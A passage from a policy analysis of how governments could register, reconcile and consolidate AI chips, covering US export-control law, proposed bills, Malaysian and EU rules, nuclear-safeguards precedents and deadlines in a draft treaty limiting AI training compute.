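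It is also doubtful whether BIS has the authority to regulate rented computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says BIS used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS also lobbied for a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it the power. It now maintains that its rules have prohibited such services to Chinese companies since October 2023, a claim that The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief. WilmerHale's doubts seem well founded, since BIS would hardly have needed the bill if it already had the power. If a court agreed, BIS could still put conditions on new shipments, but it would have much less control over chips already abroad.

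Manufacturers can demand declarations by contract. Nvidia announced on 30 November that some specialist cloud companies abroad must use its Fleet Intelligence software for Commerce Department audits. The software verifies which chips a company has and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if all of those were B200s, they would be only about 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

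### What Congress would have to add

Convergence Analysis, a research group that assessed the idea of a US chip registry before the 2024 election, thought a president could order BIS to create one. By its figures, Nvidia and AMD sold more than 95 per cent of high-end AI chips, so registering new chips when they are made would involve only two or three companies. It expected more difficulty with enforcement and foreign sales. BIS lacked the money to enforce a registry, and only Congress could provide more. To make one foreign company report a sale to another, the US would have to expand the foreign direct product rule drastically, which its allies would probably resent.

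Registering chips at the point of sale would miss those that designers make for themselves, such as Google's TPUs, and any sold before the law took effect.

The biggest gap, though, is inside the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is. Export controls apply when a chip leaves the country, or when it changes hands or use abroad. They don't cover a server that has stood in Virginia since 2023. To cover it, Congress would have to require anyone who possesses chips above a threshold to register them, regardless of when they bought them. The statute would also need penalties, a budget and a power to inspect. An executive order might achieve part of this, but the 2024 rule shows how easily the next president can undo it.

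Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for such a law. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementation act in 1998 that, together with Commerce Department regulations, bound American companies to the treaty. Scher and colleagues also suggest that the government could use eminent domain to centralise chips, though the Constitution would then require it to pay compensation. A duty only to report would not take anyone's property and should be much cheaper.

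None of the bills before Congress goes that far. The Chip Security Act covers only the location of chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that inspections, sworn company statements or location signals would each satisfy the bill. The US semiconductor industry association opposed the requirements as untested and possibly unworkable.

By November the Senate had added the bill to its version of the annual defence authorisation act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The bill was still pending on 3 December, when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted an advocate who gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65 per cent chance of passing. He runs a group that campaigns on AI safety, so his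 estimate may be optimistic.

One of the bill's sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, plans a stricter proposal for 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. If it applied inside the United States, it would create something very close to a domestic register, because an unlicensed chip could not connect.

### Malaysia, the EU and China

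Malaysia is drafting the closest thing to a national declaration duty. It already restricts re-exports of American AI chips but has had little control over chips that stay in the country. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He has asked Washington for a list of buyers so that officials can create records in a public registry (*Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, The Straits Times). When journalists asked about Speedmatrix, a company alleged to have channelled Nvidia chips to Chinese users, Johari replied that he could see no law under which to investigate a company that buys GPUs for its own data centres (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026).

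Malaysia's planned law would require data centres to disclose the number of GPUs they import, their electricity use, their locations, and the names of operators and very large customers. Only GPUs under US export controls would have to be declared. The bill should reach parliament in 2027. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, the minister did not specify whether operators would have to give models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites. The disclosures would identify operators and very large customers, which MIRI's entry omits, but so far they lack the details an inspector would need to recognise a particular chip.

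The European Union collects data on data centres and AI models, but not on chips. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report their energy and water use to an EU database each year. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so the threshold is equivalent to about 400 H100s. A European chip registry could start from that list of sites, although many of them will have no AI chips. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must also notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

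Chinese officials have quoted a national total for AI computing power, so some part of the government presumably gathers capacity figures from data centres. China also makes companies register public generative AI services. But no publicly known Chinese rule requires anyone to list individual chips, and an American law could not impose that duty for Huawei chips in Chinese data centres.

### Keeping the register secret

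Companies and governments have good reasons not to want a complete register. It would show competitors how much computing power a company has and who it buys from. It would also give a hostile state or a thief the address of every valuable cluster. MIRI's draft gives any government that might come under suspicion a further reason for concern, because one declared purpose of consolidating chips is to make them easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification without restraints could expose sensitive information and centralise power.

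Epoch AI can already list many of the largest sites from public sources. Small clusters, military sites and the exact mix of chips are more sensitive. As a precedent for protecting such information, Scher and colleagues point to the START I treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement. For companies, the 1998 chemical weapons act exempts confidential business information from public-records requests. Both arrangements keep the data from the public, but the officials who receive it can still see all of it.

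A holder could instead lodge a sealed declaration. Baker and colleagues prefer self-reporting through confidentiality-preserving technology, and the simplest tool of this kind is a cryptographic commitment. The drug company would take the line for one chip, add a long random number, and run both through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Nobody can work back from the code to the text, and changing one digit of the serial number produces a different code. Serial numbers follow patterns, so without the random number an outsider could try them all until one matched.

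The company then hashes the 24 codes in pairs and repeats this with the results until a single code is left, which it gives to the authority. If inspectors later pick line 17, the company reveals that line, its random number and at most five of the intermediate codes, while the other 23 lines stay hidden. The inspectors recalculate the final code from these. If it matches the one the authority holds, line 17 was in the declaration from the start. The proof grows very slowly with the size of the register, and for 20 million chips it would take 25 intermediate codes.

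Because of this secrecy, nobody can add up a sealed register or compare it with sales records. Two companies could also declare the same chip without anyone noticing, since their random numbers would give it different codes. A workable compromise would be to give the full list to the national authority, which can demand sales records anyway. Foreign governments would get the totals for each model and the sealed code, and could ask to open individual lines. They would still have to rely on the national authority to find duplicates and to match serial numbers with sales.

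## Checking declarations against shipment records

To check declarations against sales, a national authority can start with the number of chips that manufacturers and importers delivered to buyers in the country. It then subtracts the chips that have since left the country or been destroyed, and those that holders declared. The remainder is the number of chips unaccounted for. Accountants call this kind of comparison reconciliation.

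unaccounted for = shipped in − exported − returned − destroyed − declared

"Returned" chips are those that buyers sent back to a manufacturer abroad, usually under warranty. All five figures have to refer to the same date. The authority needs a separate balance for each chip model, because models differ so much in computing power.

### An invented example

Consider an imaginary country that has only one model of chip.

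| Entry | Chips | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped in | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Exported | 60,000 | 3,000 |
| Destroyed | 30,000 | 6,000 |
| Returned | 15,000 | 1,500 |
| Declared | 870,000 | 4,350 |
| Unaccounted for | 25,000 | about 8,400 |

A standard error is the typical size of the mistake in a figure. If mistakes follow a bell curve, the true value lies within one standard error about two times in three. Independent mistakes partly cancel out, so the authority adds their squares and takes the square root:

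√(2,000² + 3,000² + 6,000² + 1,500² + 4,350²) ≈ 8,400

The gap is about three times as large. If no chips were missing, random mistakes would produce a gap this large only about once in 700 balances. The authority therefore has good reason to think chips are missing, though the number could be between about 9,000 and 41,000. It doesn't yet know why. Smugglers, a secret government project or a careless scrap dealer could each account for the gap.

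The calculation also shows that the record of destroyed chips should be improved first. Destroyed chips are only 3 per cent of shipments, but they account for half of the variance. Halving the error in their count would cut the combined error to about 6,600, while removing the error in the shipment figure altogether would only cut it to 8,100.

An authority could estimate the errors by auditing samples. If about 5 per cent of the declared entries are duplicates or refer to chips that have gone, a check of 1,900 random entries would measure that share with a standard error of half a percentage point, or 4,350 of the 870,000 chips, as shown in the table. The authority could also check whether an entry is plausible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced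 about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a million chips would need some 13,500 replacements in three years. If the imaginary country had built up its stock over three years, its 45,000 destroyed and returned chips would be more than three times the number that failures alone would explain, and the authority should ask for the scrap certificates.

Before it sees the result, the authority also has to decide how large a gap will trigger an inquiry. If it accepts a false alarm in one balance out of twenty, the threshold here is about 13,800 chips. A real loss would have to be about 27,600 chips, or 3.3 standard errors, for the measured gap to exceed that threshold 19 times out of 20. That may be tolerable for export enforcement, but it is much too coarse for MIRI's draft treaty, because 1,000 hidden H100s could exceed the treaty's training limit in twelve days.

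### A 1 per cent error on 20 million chips

Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If each were one chip, an error of 1 per cent would leave 200,000 chips in doubt, enough for 200 hidden clusters of 1,000 chips. If that were the standard error, a worldwide comparison of declarations with shipment records could reliably detect only losses of about 660,000 chips or more. Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled into China is also 660,000 H100-equivalents, so the comparison could barely detect the largest known leak.

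A 1 per cent error matters more when the holders all make the same mistake. Suppose 400 companies hold 50,000 chips each and each miscounts by about 500. If their mistakes are unrelated, most of them cancel, and the error in the total is about 10,000. But if all 400 misread the same instruction, for example by leaving out spare chips in boxes, the errors add up to about 200,000. A clear definition of what to count could therefore improve the total more than careful counting by any single company.

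Serial numbers would remove much of the remaining uncertainty. The authority could cross each chip off the manufacturer's list when it found the number in a declaration, an export form or a scrap certificate. This would leave a list of the 25,000 unmatched chips and the first buyer of each. Matching would also expose discrepancies that cancel out in the totals. If two companies both declared the same 10,000 chips while a third hid 10,000 others, the totals would still balance.

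### Who holds the records

An AI chip passes through several companies before anyone switches it on, and most of them keep a record of it.

| Company | What its records can show | What they usually leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Chip foundry, such as TSMC | Working chips delivered to each designer | Who buys the finished product |
| Memory maker | Memory stacks sold for each product | Which chip each stack ended up on |
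| Designer, such as Nvidia | Serial numbers, first customers, warranty claims | Later owners |
| Server builder, such as Dell or Supermicro | Which chips went into which server, and its delivery address | Where the buyer moved the server |
| Distributor | Sales to resellers | The resellers' customers |
| Reseller | The buyer's name, as the buyer gave it | The real user, if the buyer is a front |
| Buyer | Receipts and equipment lists | Whatever the buyer wants to hide |

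Records from the top of the supply chain are useful because few companies produce them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. Memory sales can help check a chip designer's production figures. Each H100, for example, has five working stacks of memory. If the memory makers had sold 5.5 million stacks for H100s and Nvidia reported making a million H100s, the extra 500,000 stacks would be enough for 100,000 more chips. Some of these would be spares or scrap, but someone would have to account for them.

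Such cross-checks matter most when one government doubts another. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Onni Aarne and James Petrie expect a "census" of existing chips drawn from the makers' records and any government registers. They warn that governments may be able to make companies in their jurisdiction falsify those records. To understate Nvidia's output convincingly, the United States would need false records from companies in Taiwan and South Korea as well. China could understate Huawei's output more easily, because Huawei and its main foundry, SMIC, are both Chinese. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could prove the absence of secret government data centres, but they think a census could reduce the missing computing power until it mattered no more than other marginal sources, such as consumer chips.

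Future production is easier to verify than past production. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. Baker describes how inspectors could monitor them by attaching meters to the chip-making machines, comparing output with purchases of raw materials, and watching the gates for undeclared shipments. These methods would not help recount chips made in 2023, for which an authority has only the companies' records. Scher and Thiergart still expect a significant fraction of existing chips to be traceable because there are few producers.

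### Where the trail breaks

The record of a chip's sales usually breaks off between the distributor and the final user. Avellar and Grunewald name three major distributors of Nvidia's chips (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics), but these companies rarely sell to end customers and instead supply many smaller resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens to the chips once a reseller has them, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them. American law requires them to follow up warning signs and forbids them to avoid learning inconvenient facts. Foreign resellers are also subject to American export law, but an American official who wants to see their books generally needs another government's help.

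For these reasons Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to follow every chip, and propose tracing a random sample from one company to the next. An auditor would first compare the export licence with the purchase order, the invoice and the buyer's statement about the intended use. The auditor would then compare those papers with the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading (the carrier's receipt for the goods) and the warehouse's record of what arrived. This would reveal, for example, that only 760 chips from a shipment of 800 had reached the warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald expect language models to do much of the reading, but they rate document checks as having low effectiveness on their own, since smugglers can forge papers and hide behind shell companies.

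Recent criminal cases support that rating. On 1 October 2026 police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. According to the indictment, the company used false end-user paperwork to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. In an earlier case, prosecutors charged two people from the Los Angeles area over shipments that allegedly ran from October 2022 to July 2025. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper that proposes using mobile networks to authorise chips, notes that investigators in such cases worked out the route from shipping and payment records months or years later, so the records existed but nobody had compared them in time.

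The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, also finds gaps in enforcement at this point in the chain, although the rules already require exporters to trace end users. It recommends stronger and more consistent checks on intermediaries. A simple version would require every reseller to file the serial number and buyer of each chip it sold, as distributors already could. A fraudulent reseller would still lie, but it would have to name a false buyer for a particular chip, and the authority could then ask that buyer to confirm the purchase.

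Avellar and Grunewald note that American export records show cumulative shipments, whereas an inspector needs to know what is in the building today. An authority that relied on these records alone would still count a server as present in Singapore after its owner had sold it to someone in Jakarta. General record-keeping rules do not require companies to keep inventory logs, but when the two wrote, in September 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required logs and half-yearly reports from the foreign data centres in its authorisation scheme.

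Even honest records can disagree because of timing. If the authority compared the makers' sales only with the data centres' declarations, every chip still on its way to a data centre would appear to be missing. The authority could ask warehouses and server builders to declare their stock too, or add an entry for chips in transit. Baker suggests requiring sites to hold chips for a minimum period between receiving them and sending them on, so that an operator can't explain every missing chip by claiming to have just shipped it.

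A national balance can also put the gap in the wrong country. Suppose a Malaysian company imports 10,000 chips and smuggles them to a hidden site in China. Malaysia's balance will show 10,000 chips missing, while China's will show no gap because the chips never entered its "shipped in" figure. The national accounts therefore have to be combined into a world account, in which each country's recorded exports are matched against other countries' recorded imports. A register limited to the United States and China would miss this route unless the comparison included manufacturers' worldwide sales.

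Checking declarations against shipment records will not detect a chip that somebody has declared but no longer has. In the 2026 case against people associated with Supermicro, prosecutors allege that the defendants replaced servers they had already sent to China with non-working copies bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. The servers would still have been accounted for on paper, and only a physical check could have revealed that they were gone.

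The usefulness of these records also depends on the size of the cluster. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from the large designers, from smaller chip companies such as Cerebras and Groq, and from server builders. They argue that even a classified government project will probably have bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. For a government searching its own territory, they rate the records as very useful down to clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents, but only somewhat useful at 100 or 16. For foreign inspectors, they give the top rating down to 16. That looks optimistic, because they also suggest that foreign inspectors might see only samples of the sales data, and a sample could easily miss a small cluster.

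Koopmanschap and Barten draw a more modest conclusion from the same kind of evidence. They think further tracing would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, and treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That cluster would surely be much smaller, since the missing chips are unlikely to all be in one place.

### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have long used the same kind of balance. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and then reports every change. For each part of a plant, the operator periodically measures what is there and calculates the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

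MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock

In a plant that handles uranium or plutonium as powder, liquid or gas, material unaccounted for (MUF) is almost never exactly zero. Scales and chemical samples are slightly inaccurate, and some material sticks to the pipes. The IAEA expects an error of about 1 per cent in the plutonium balance of a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. A large plant can separate 8 tonnes a year, so the error is about 80 kilograms. The agency treats 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb. An operator could therefore steal enough for several bombs without the theft clearly showing up in the balance, so the agency also uses seals and cameras.

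Chips are easier to account for than bulk nuclear material, some of which can be left behind in pipes. Each chip has a number, and inspectors can count chips individually, as they do the sealed fuel assemblies at an ordinary power reactor. For items counted this way, the IAEA expects material unaccounted for (MUF) to be exactly zero, and any other result needs an explanation. The same standard would be reasonable for chips in a single data centre with a good equipment list.

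A whole country's first chip balance would be less exact. Individual chips can be counted, but the authority would be combining old invoices, export forms and scrap records from many companies, and these contain errors, as measurements of nuclear material do. The authority could borrow another practice from nuclear accounting and compare successive balances. Honest mistakes should make the gap between shipment records and declarations rise in some quarters and fall in others. If 3,000 chips disappeared every quarter, no single quarter's balance in the invented example would trigger an inquiry, but the gap would grow by 24,000 over two years.

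Baker notes that enriching uranium to weapons grade scatters characteristic particles that nuclear inspectors can detect some distance away, while chips leave no comparable trace. A chip inspector would therefore have less physical evidence for checking the paperwork.

### First declarations in South Africa, North Korea and Iraq

A first declaration is the hardest to check because inspectors have no verified opening stock to start from. They have to reconstruct years of past production from whatever records survive, as they would with chips already sold. The IAEA faced this problem in three countries in the early 1990s.

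South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material at the end of October. It did not mention that it had built six nuclear bombs and recently dismantled them. Inspectors used operating records to calculate how much highly enriched uranium its pilot enrichment plant could have produced, and the result appeared to exceed the declared amount. Small errors matter in such calculations because enrichment leaves behind large amounts of depleted uranium. An error of 0.02 percentage points in the uranium-235 content of 100 tonnes of it changes the balance by 20 kilograms, close to the 25 kilograms the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb.

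In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons programme and invited inspectors to examine it. That September, almost two years after the declaration, the IAEA reported that the plant's possible output was consistent with what South Africa had declared. The apparent gap seems to have come from uncertain measurements and records. The government had concealed the bombs, but there is no good evidence that it kept back any uranium. The agency had also warned that it was hard to prove a first inventory complete in a country with a long-running nuclear programme. Inspectors were able to reach their conclusion because South Africa opened its records and let them question its staff.

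In May 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples from the plant and its waste. Plutonium slowly produces americium after separation, so the amount of americium shows roughly when the separation happened. The samples pointed to several operations over about three years, and the plutonium did not match the waste supposedly left from separating it. The agency concluded that North Korea had separated more than it had declared, though it couldn't tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

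In February 1993 the IAEA asked to visit two sites that it suspected of holding undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. Inspectors had shown within ten months that the declaration was false, but they never established how much plutonium was missing, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The declared figures were consistent with one another, and only chemical analysis showed that they were false. Chips can't be dated by chemical analysis. An inspector could learn from an undeclared H100's serial number when Nvidia made it, but not what its owner had used it for.

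Iraq's case lasted longest and involved both cheating and poor records. The ceasefire terms after the Gulf War required it to declare its weapons programmes in April 1991. Iraq denied having a nuclear weapons programme and listed little beyond material that the IAEA already inspected. In June inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site, and in July Iraq admitted to a secret enrichment effort. More came out in 1995, when a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein defected and Iraq handed over a large collection of documents. Iraq had also planned to take uranium from a reactor under IAEA inspection. Baker recounts that it cancelled the plan after the coalition's bombing happened to destroy other equipment it needed. Routine accounting had shown no sign of the weapons programme, because most of it used sites and materials that were not in the accounts.

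The opposite happened with Iraq's chemical weapons. Iraq said it had used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an air force document found by inspectors recorded only 13,000. In January 2003 the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the 6,500 missing bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, which inspectors had to assume was unaccounted for. The United States and its allies invaded two months later. The American-led team that then searched the country found no militarily significant stockpile, and judged that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Troops later found about 5,000 old chemical munitions, many of them corroded.

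Bombs can be counted, as chips can, yet twelve years of work had still not accounted for all of Iraq's. Iraq had destroyed weapons without witnesses or adequate paperwork, so it could not prove what it declared even where that was broadly true. Companies that threw out failed chips in 2023 or 2024 without a disposal certificate would have the same difficulty with a registry.

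## What to do with chips already installed, and in what order

Once an authority has a list of the chips in its country, it has to decide what to do with them. It can monitor chips already at large sites, move small holdings into those sites, let old chips age out while it registers only new ones, or destroy the existing chips. It can also combine these options. MIRI's draft treaty relies mainly on the first two.

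Monitoring in place suits large data centres best. Scher and colleagues propose turning existing sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities, provided the operators can install seals and other security equipment. Sites of this size are hard to hide, and their chips can keep serving customers during the change. Leaving the chips in place also avoids moving thousands of them by road, when they would be easiest to divert. If an operator can't secure a building, the chips in it have to be moved.

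Moving chips makes more sense for small holdings, because inspectors can't keep a permanent watch on every university server room. If 10,000 organisations each held 24 H100s, they would have 240,000 in total. Amazon's New Carlisle site already held more chips than that in June 2025, so inspectors could watch one site instead of 10,000. Scher and colleagues would move clusters smaller than 1,000 H100-equivalents but leave open what happens to those between 1,000 and 10,000. Article V sets no maximum number of sites, though the coalition's technical body could order a country to consolidate further. The article suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any site within 12 hours from an international airport.

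Letting old chips age out is the cheapest option. The authority would register only newly made chips, so it would not have to search for old ones or impose duties on their owners. The best argument for this is that total computing power is growing so fast that today's chips will soon be a small part of it.

Destruction is the most thorough option. A destroyed chip needs no guards, and no government can seize it if the agreement collapses. States have accepted such losses before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed most of the 97 production facilities they declared. But AI chips have many harmless uses, and Scher and colleagues want existing AI services to continue. They would still require a state that leaves the agreement to hand over its covered clusters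 or permanently disable them.

Destroying the stock would also achieve little while factories kept making chips. At the growth rate of the year to mid-2026, manufacturers would replace all of it in about nine months.

### How quickly old chips would age out

If total computing power grows by a factor of g each year, the chips that exist today will make up 1/g² of the total after two years and 1/g³ after three. Epoch AI has estimated g at 2.3 for Nvidia's chips alone since 2019, and at 3.3 for all the major designers since 2022, a period that includes the surge in sales after ChatGPT. Its latest figure for all chips, covering the year to mid-2026, is 2.6.

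| Growth per year | Basis | Today's chips after two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | Major designers since 2022 | 9% | 3% |
| 2.6 times | All chips, year to mid-2026 | 15% | 6% |
| 2.3 times | Nvidia since 2019 | 19% | 8% |
| 1.1 times | Illustration of a cap on production | 83% | 75% |
| 1.0 times | No production | 100% | 100% |

If computing power keeps growing at the current rate, a register of new chips would cover about 85 per cent of it after two years. Epoch AI's growth rate of 2.5 for new chips alone gives nearly the same result. However, Epoch AI also sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant.

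The register would have to start with the next chip sold, whatever its model. If it started with the next new model, it would fill up much more slowly, because factories keep making old models for years. Epoch AI finds that, with the total growing 2.3-fold a year, older generations tend to fall below half of it only about four years after their introduction.

The extrapolation used earlier puts the stock at about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of September 2026. Two years later those chips would be 15 per cent of some 270 million, but apart from failures all 40 million would still exist, unregistered. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report a similar pattern in the news article *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, with the world on pace for about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, ten times their figure for 2026.

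The argument fails altogether if production stops, and a treaty like MIRI's would come close to stopping it. Article VI would halt production at any factory that inspectors can't monitor. It would also let the coalition cap annual output at enough to replace ageing chips and expand the stock modestly. If production only replaced failed chips and 5 per cent of the stock failed each year, 90 per cent of today's chips would still be running after two years and 60 per cent after ten.

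Enforcement would be awkward even during a boom, because owners could lawfully keep unregistered old chips. An inspector who found 1,000 unregistered H100s would have to prove that the owner had bought them after the register began, and the serial numbers would not show when the chips last changed hands.

### Four deadlines, from the first day to the second year

Scher and colleagues would secure the largest clusters first, because these could break the training limit soonest and are the easiest to find. They set four deadlines in an appendix on locating chips. The third column below shows how long the smallest cluster in each group would take to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit for a training run, at half its peak speed on 8-bit numbers.

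| Deadline | Clusters, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach the limit | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 | 1.2 days | Send staff to the biggest sites to stop removals; require every holder to report |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | 12 days | Search server makers' records; interview builders and maintenance staff; visit suspected sites |
| Day 100 | Above 100 | 117 days | Move clusters below 1,000; check the purchases of start-ups and research organisations |
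| Year 2 | Above 16 | 731 days | Track down the remaining small clusters |

Each deadline falls close to the time in the third column, so the smallest clusters in each group could barely complete a forbidden run before the authorities reached them. Larger clusters could do much more. One with 9,000 H100s, due on day 10, could do nearly eight times the permitted computation by then. One with 90 would reach the limit in about 130 days and could do five times that much computation before the end of the second year. The agreement would forbid such runs from the start, but the authorities would not yet be there to detect them.

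The schedule also assumes that by the first day, authorities will already be monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents and preparing buildings to receive smaller clusters. Companies that expect the agreement could install monitoring equipment early, so that inspectors would only have to check it.

A government would use different tools to find clusters of different sizes. Scher and colleagues rate eleven of these tools for use on a government's own territory. One column covers clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 because the ratings for both are the same.

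| Tool | 10,000 and above | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Sales and supply records | very useful | very useful | somewhat | somewhat |
| Inspections | very useful | very useful | very useful | somewhat |
| Interviews and informants | very useful | very useful | very useful | somewhat |
| Satellites and aircraft | very useful | somewhat | – | – |
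| Electricity monitoring | somewhat | – | – | – |
| Purchase and storage programmes | – | somewhat | very useful | very useful |
| Watching the black market | – | somewhat | very useful | very useful |
| Sting operations | – | – | very useful | very useful |
| Tracking by firmware | – | – | somewhat | somewhat |
| Whistleblowers | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat |

The ratings are judgements, and Scher and colleagues give no measured detection rates to support them. Only mandatory reporting gets the top rating at every size, but it depends on owners telling the truth. Honest owners would report their chips, which would leave investigators with fewer suspects. Below about 1,000 chips, a government would rely mostly on police work and on paying people to come forward. Firmware could help a little, since a manufacturer could bundle location tracking with security patches, but owners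 could refuse the update.

### The assumption that most chips are in big clusters

Scher and colleagues expect the early deadlines to secure most chips, even though most clusters would take much longer. They base this on a Pareto distribution fitted to the data in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. In such a distribution, many clusters are small and a few are enormous, and the number of clusters above a given size falls by a constant factor each time that size increases tenfold.

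That factor heavily affects how much the first day would achieve. The table below shows two illustrative cases, assuming the smallest cluster has 16 H100-equivalents and the largest has a million.

| Share of computing power in clusters | If ten times fewer clusters exceed each tenfold larger size | If about three times fewer do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 (day 1) | 42% | 90% |
| Above 1,000 (day 10) | 63% | 97% |
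| Above 100 (day 100) | 83% | 99% |

Both cases follow a Pareto distribution, but the authorities would secure less than half of the computing power on day 1 in the first case and nearly all of it in the second. The dataset used for the fit isn't enough to tell which case is closer to reality, because it covers only a small part of the world's capacity and probably misses small clusters most often.

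Direct counts give better evidence about large sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database of individual sites, covered an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power at 86 sites in September 2026. Inspectors could reach that share by visiting those sites, whose addresses are already known. The sites average about 100,000 H100-equivalents each, even if the 44 per cent is applied to the smaller world stock at the end of 2025. The five largest owners, which held 71 per cent of capacity at that time, could direct inspectors to more sites. The early stages would therefore probably secure most of the computing power, though 90 per cent on the first day looks optimistic.

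### The conflict with Article V

The schedule in the appendix conflicts with Article V of the draft treaty. Article V gives each country 120 days to locate, inventory and consolidate every covered cluster, but the appendix leaves clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents until the second year. A government that followed the appendix and was still searching for these clusters on day 121 would be in breach of Article V.

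In the notes to Article V, the drafters offer another timetable that could replace the single deadline. Countries would declare and centralise sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. A site with 20,000 H100s would then have 40 days, rather than the one day allowed under the appendix. The same example timetable appears in an earlier version of the treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It.

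Negotiators could remove the conflict by setting separate deadlines for declaring chips and moving them. All holders would declare their clusters within 120 days, and the largest clusters would then move first. The imaginary drug company with 24 H100s would appear in the register by 1 May 2027 but could keep its servers until late 2028. This carries some risk, because 24 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 16 months. An inspector could visit the company once or twice in that time, which would be easier than finding room for its servers immediately.

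### Keeping, storing or selling the chips

After consolidation, the drug company would still own its three servers, but they would be in a monitored data centre and the company would have to log in to use them. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too burdensome.

Moving the chips would be harder for some owners than the draft suggests. A hospital may not be allowed to send patient records to another organisation's building, and a laboratory may need its servers next to the instruments that feed them data. Small holders may also have bought their own chips to avoid depending on a cloud company. The draft doesn't settle who would pay for transport, rack space and repairs, and these bills could matter more to a university than losing physical possession.

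Governments could offer chip owners a choice of two programmes. In a storage programme, the owner keeps the chips and houses them in a monitored facility, perhaps with subsidised electricity. In a purchase programme, the government buys the chips and installs them in such a facility. It could also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them for use in an unmonitored cluster. Scher and colleagues think such programmes could make up a large part of the consolidation effort.

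Free electricity alone would be a weak incentive. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips. Running one chip for a year takes about 12,000 kilowatt-hours, which at 10 cents each costs $1,200, or around 5 per cent of the chip's price. Free electricity might persuade an owner who was already planning to rent space, but probably not one who wanted to keep the chip.

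### Compensation and the cost of a buy-out

If owners refused and the American government took their chips by eminent domain, the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause would usually require it to pay the chips' market value on the day of the taking. It's less clear whether the government would have to pay owners who keep their chips but must move them.

Such owners could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the government took property when it made raisin growers set aside part of their crop for it, even though the growers kept an interest in any proceeds. The government would reply that it claims no chips for itself and only regulates where people may use them. When a rule merely restricts the use of property, courts weigh the owner's economic loss and reasonable expectations against the purpose of the rule, and owners seldom win. Remote access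 would help the government's case by reducing the owner's loss.

Permanent inspectors at large private sites could raise a similar dispute. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a California rule giving union organisers access to farms was a taking, but said that government health and safety inspections would generally not be takings. Lawyers could argue for years about whether treaty inspectors are more like the union organisers or the health and safety inspectors.

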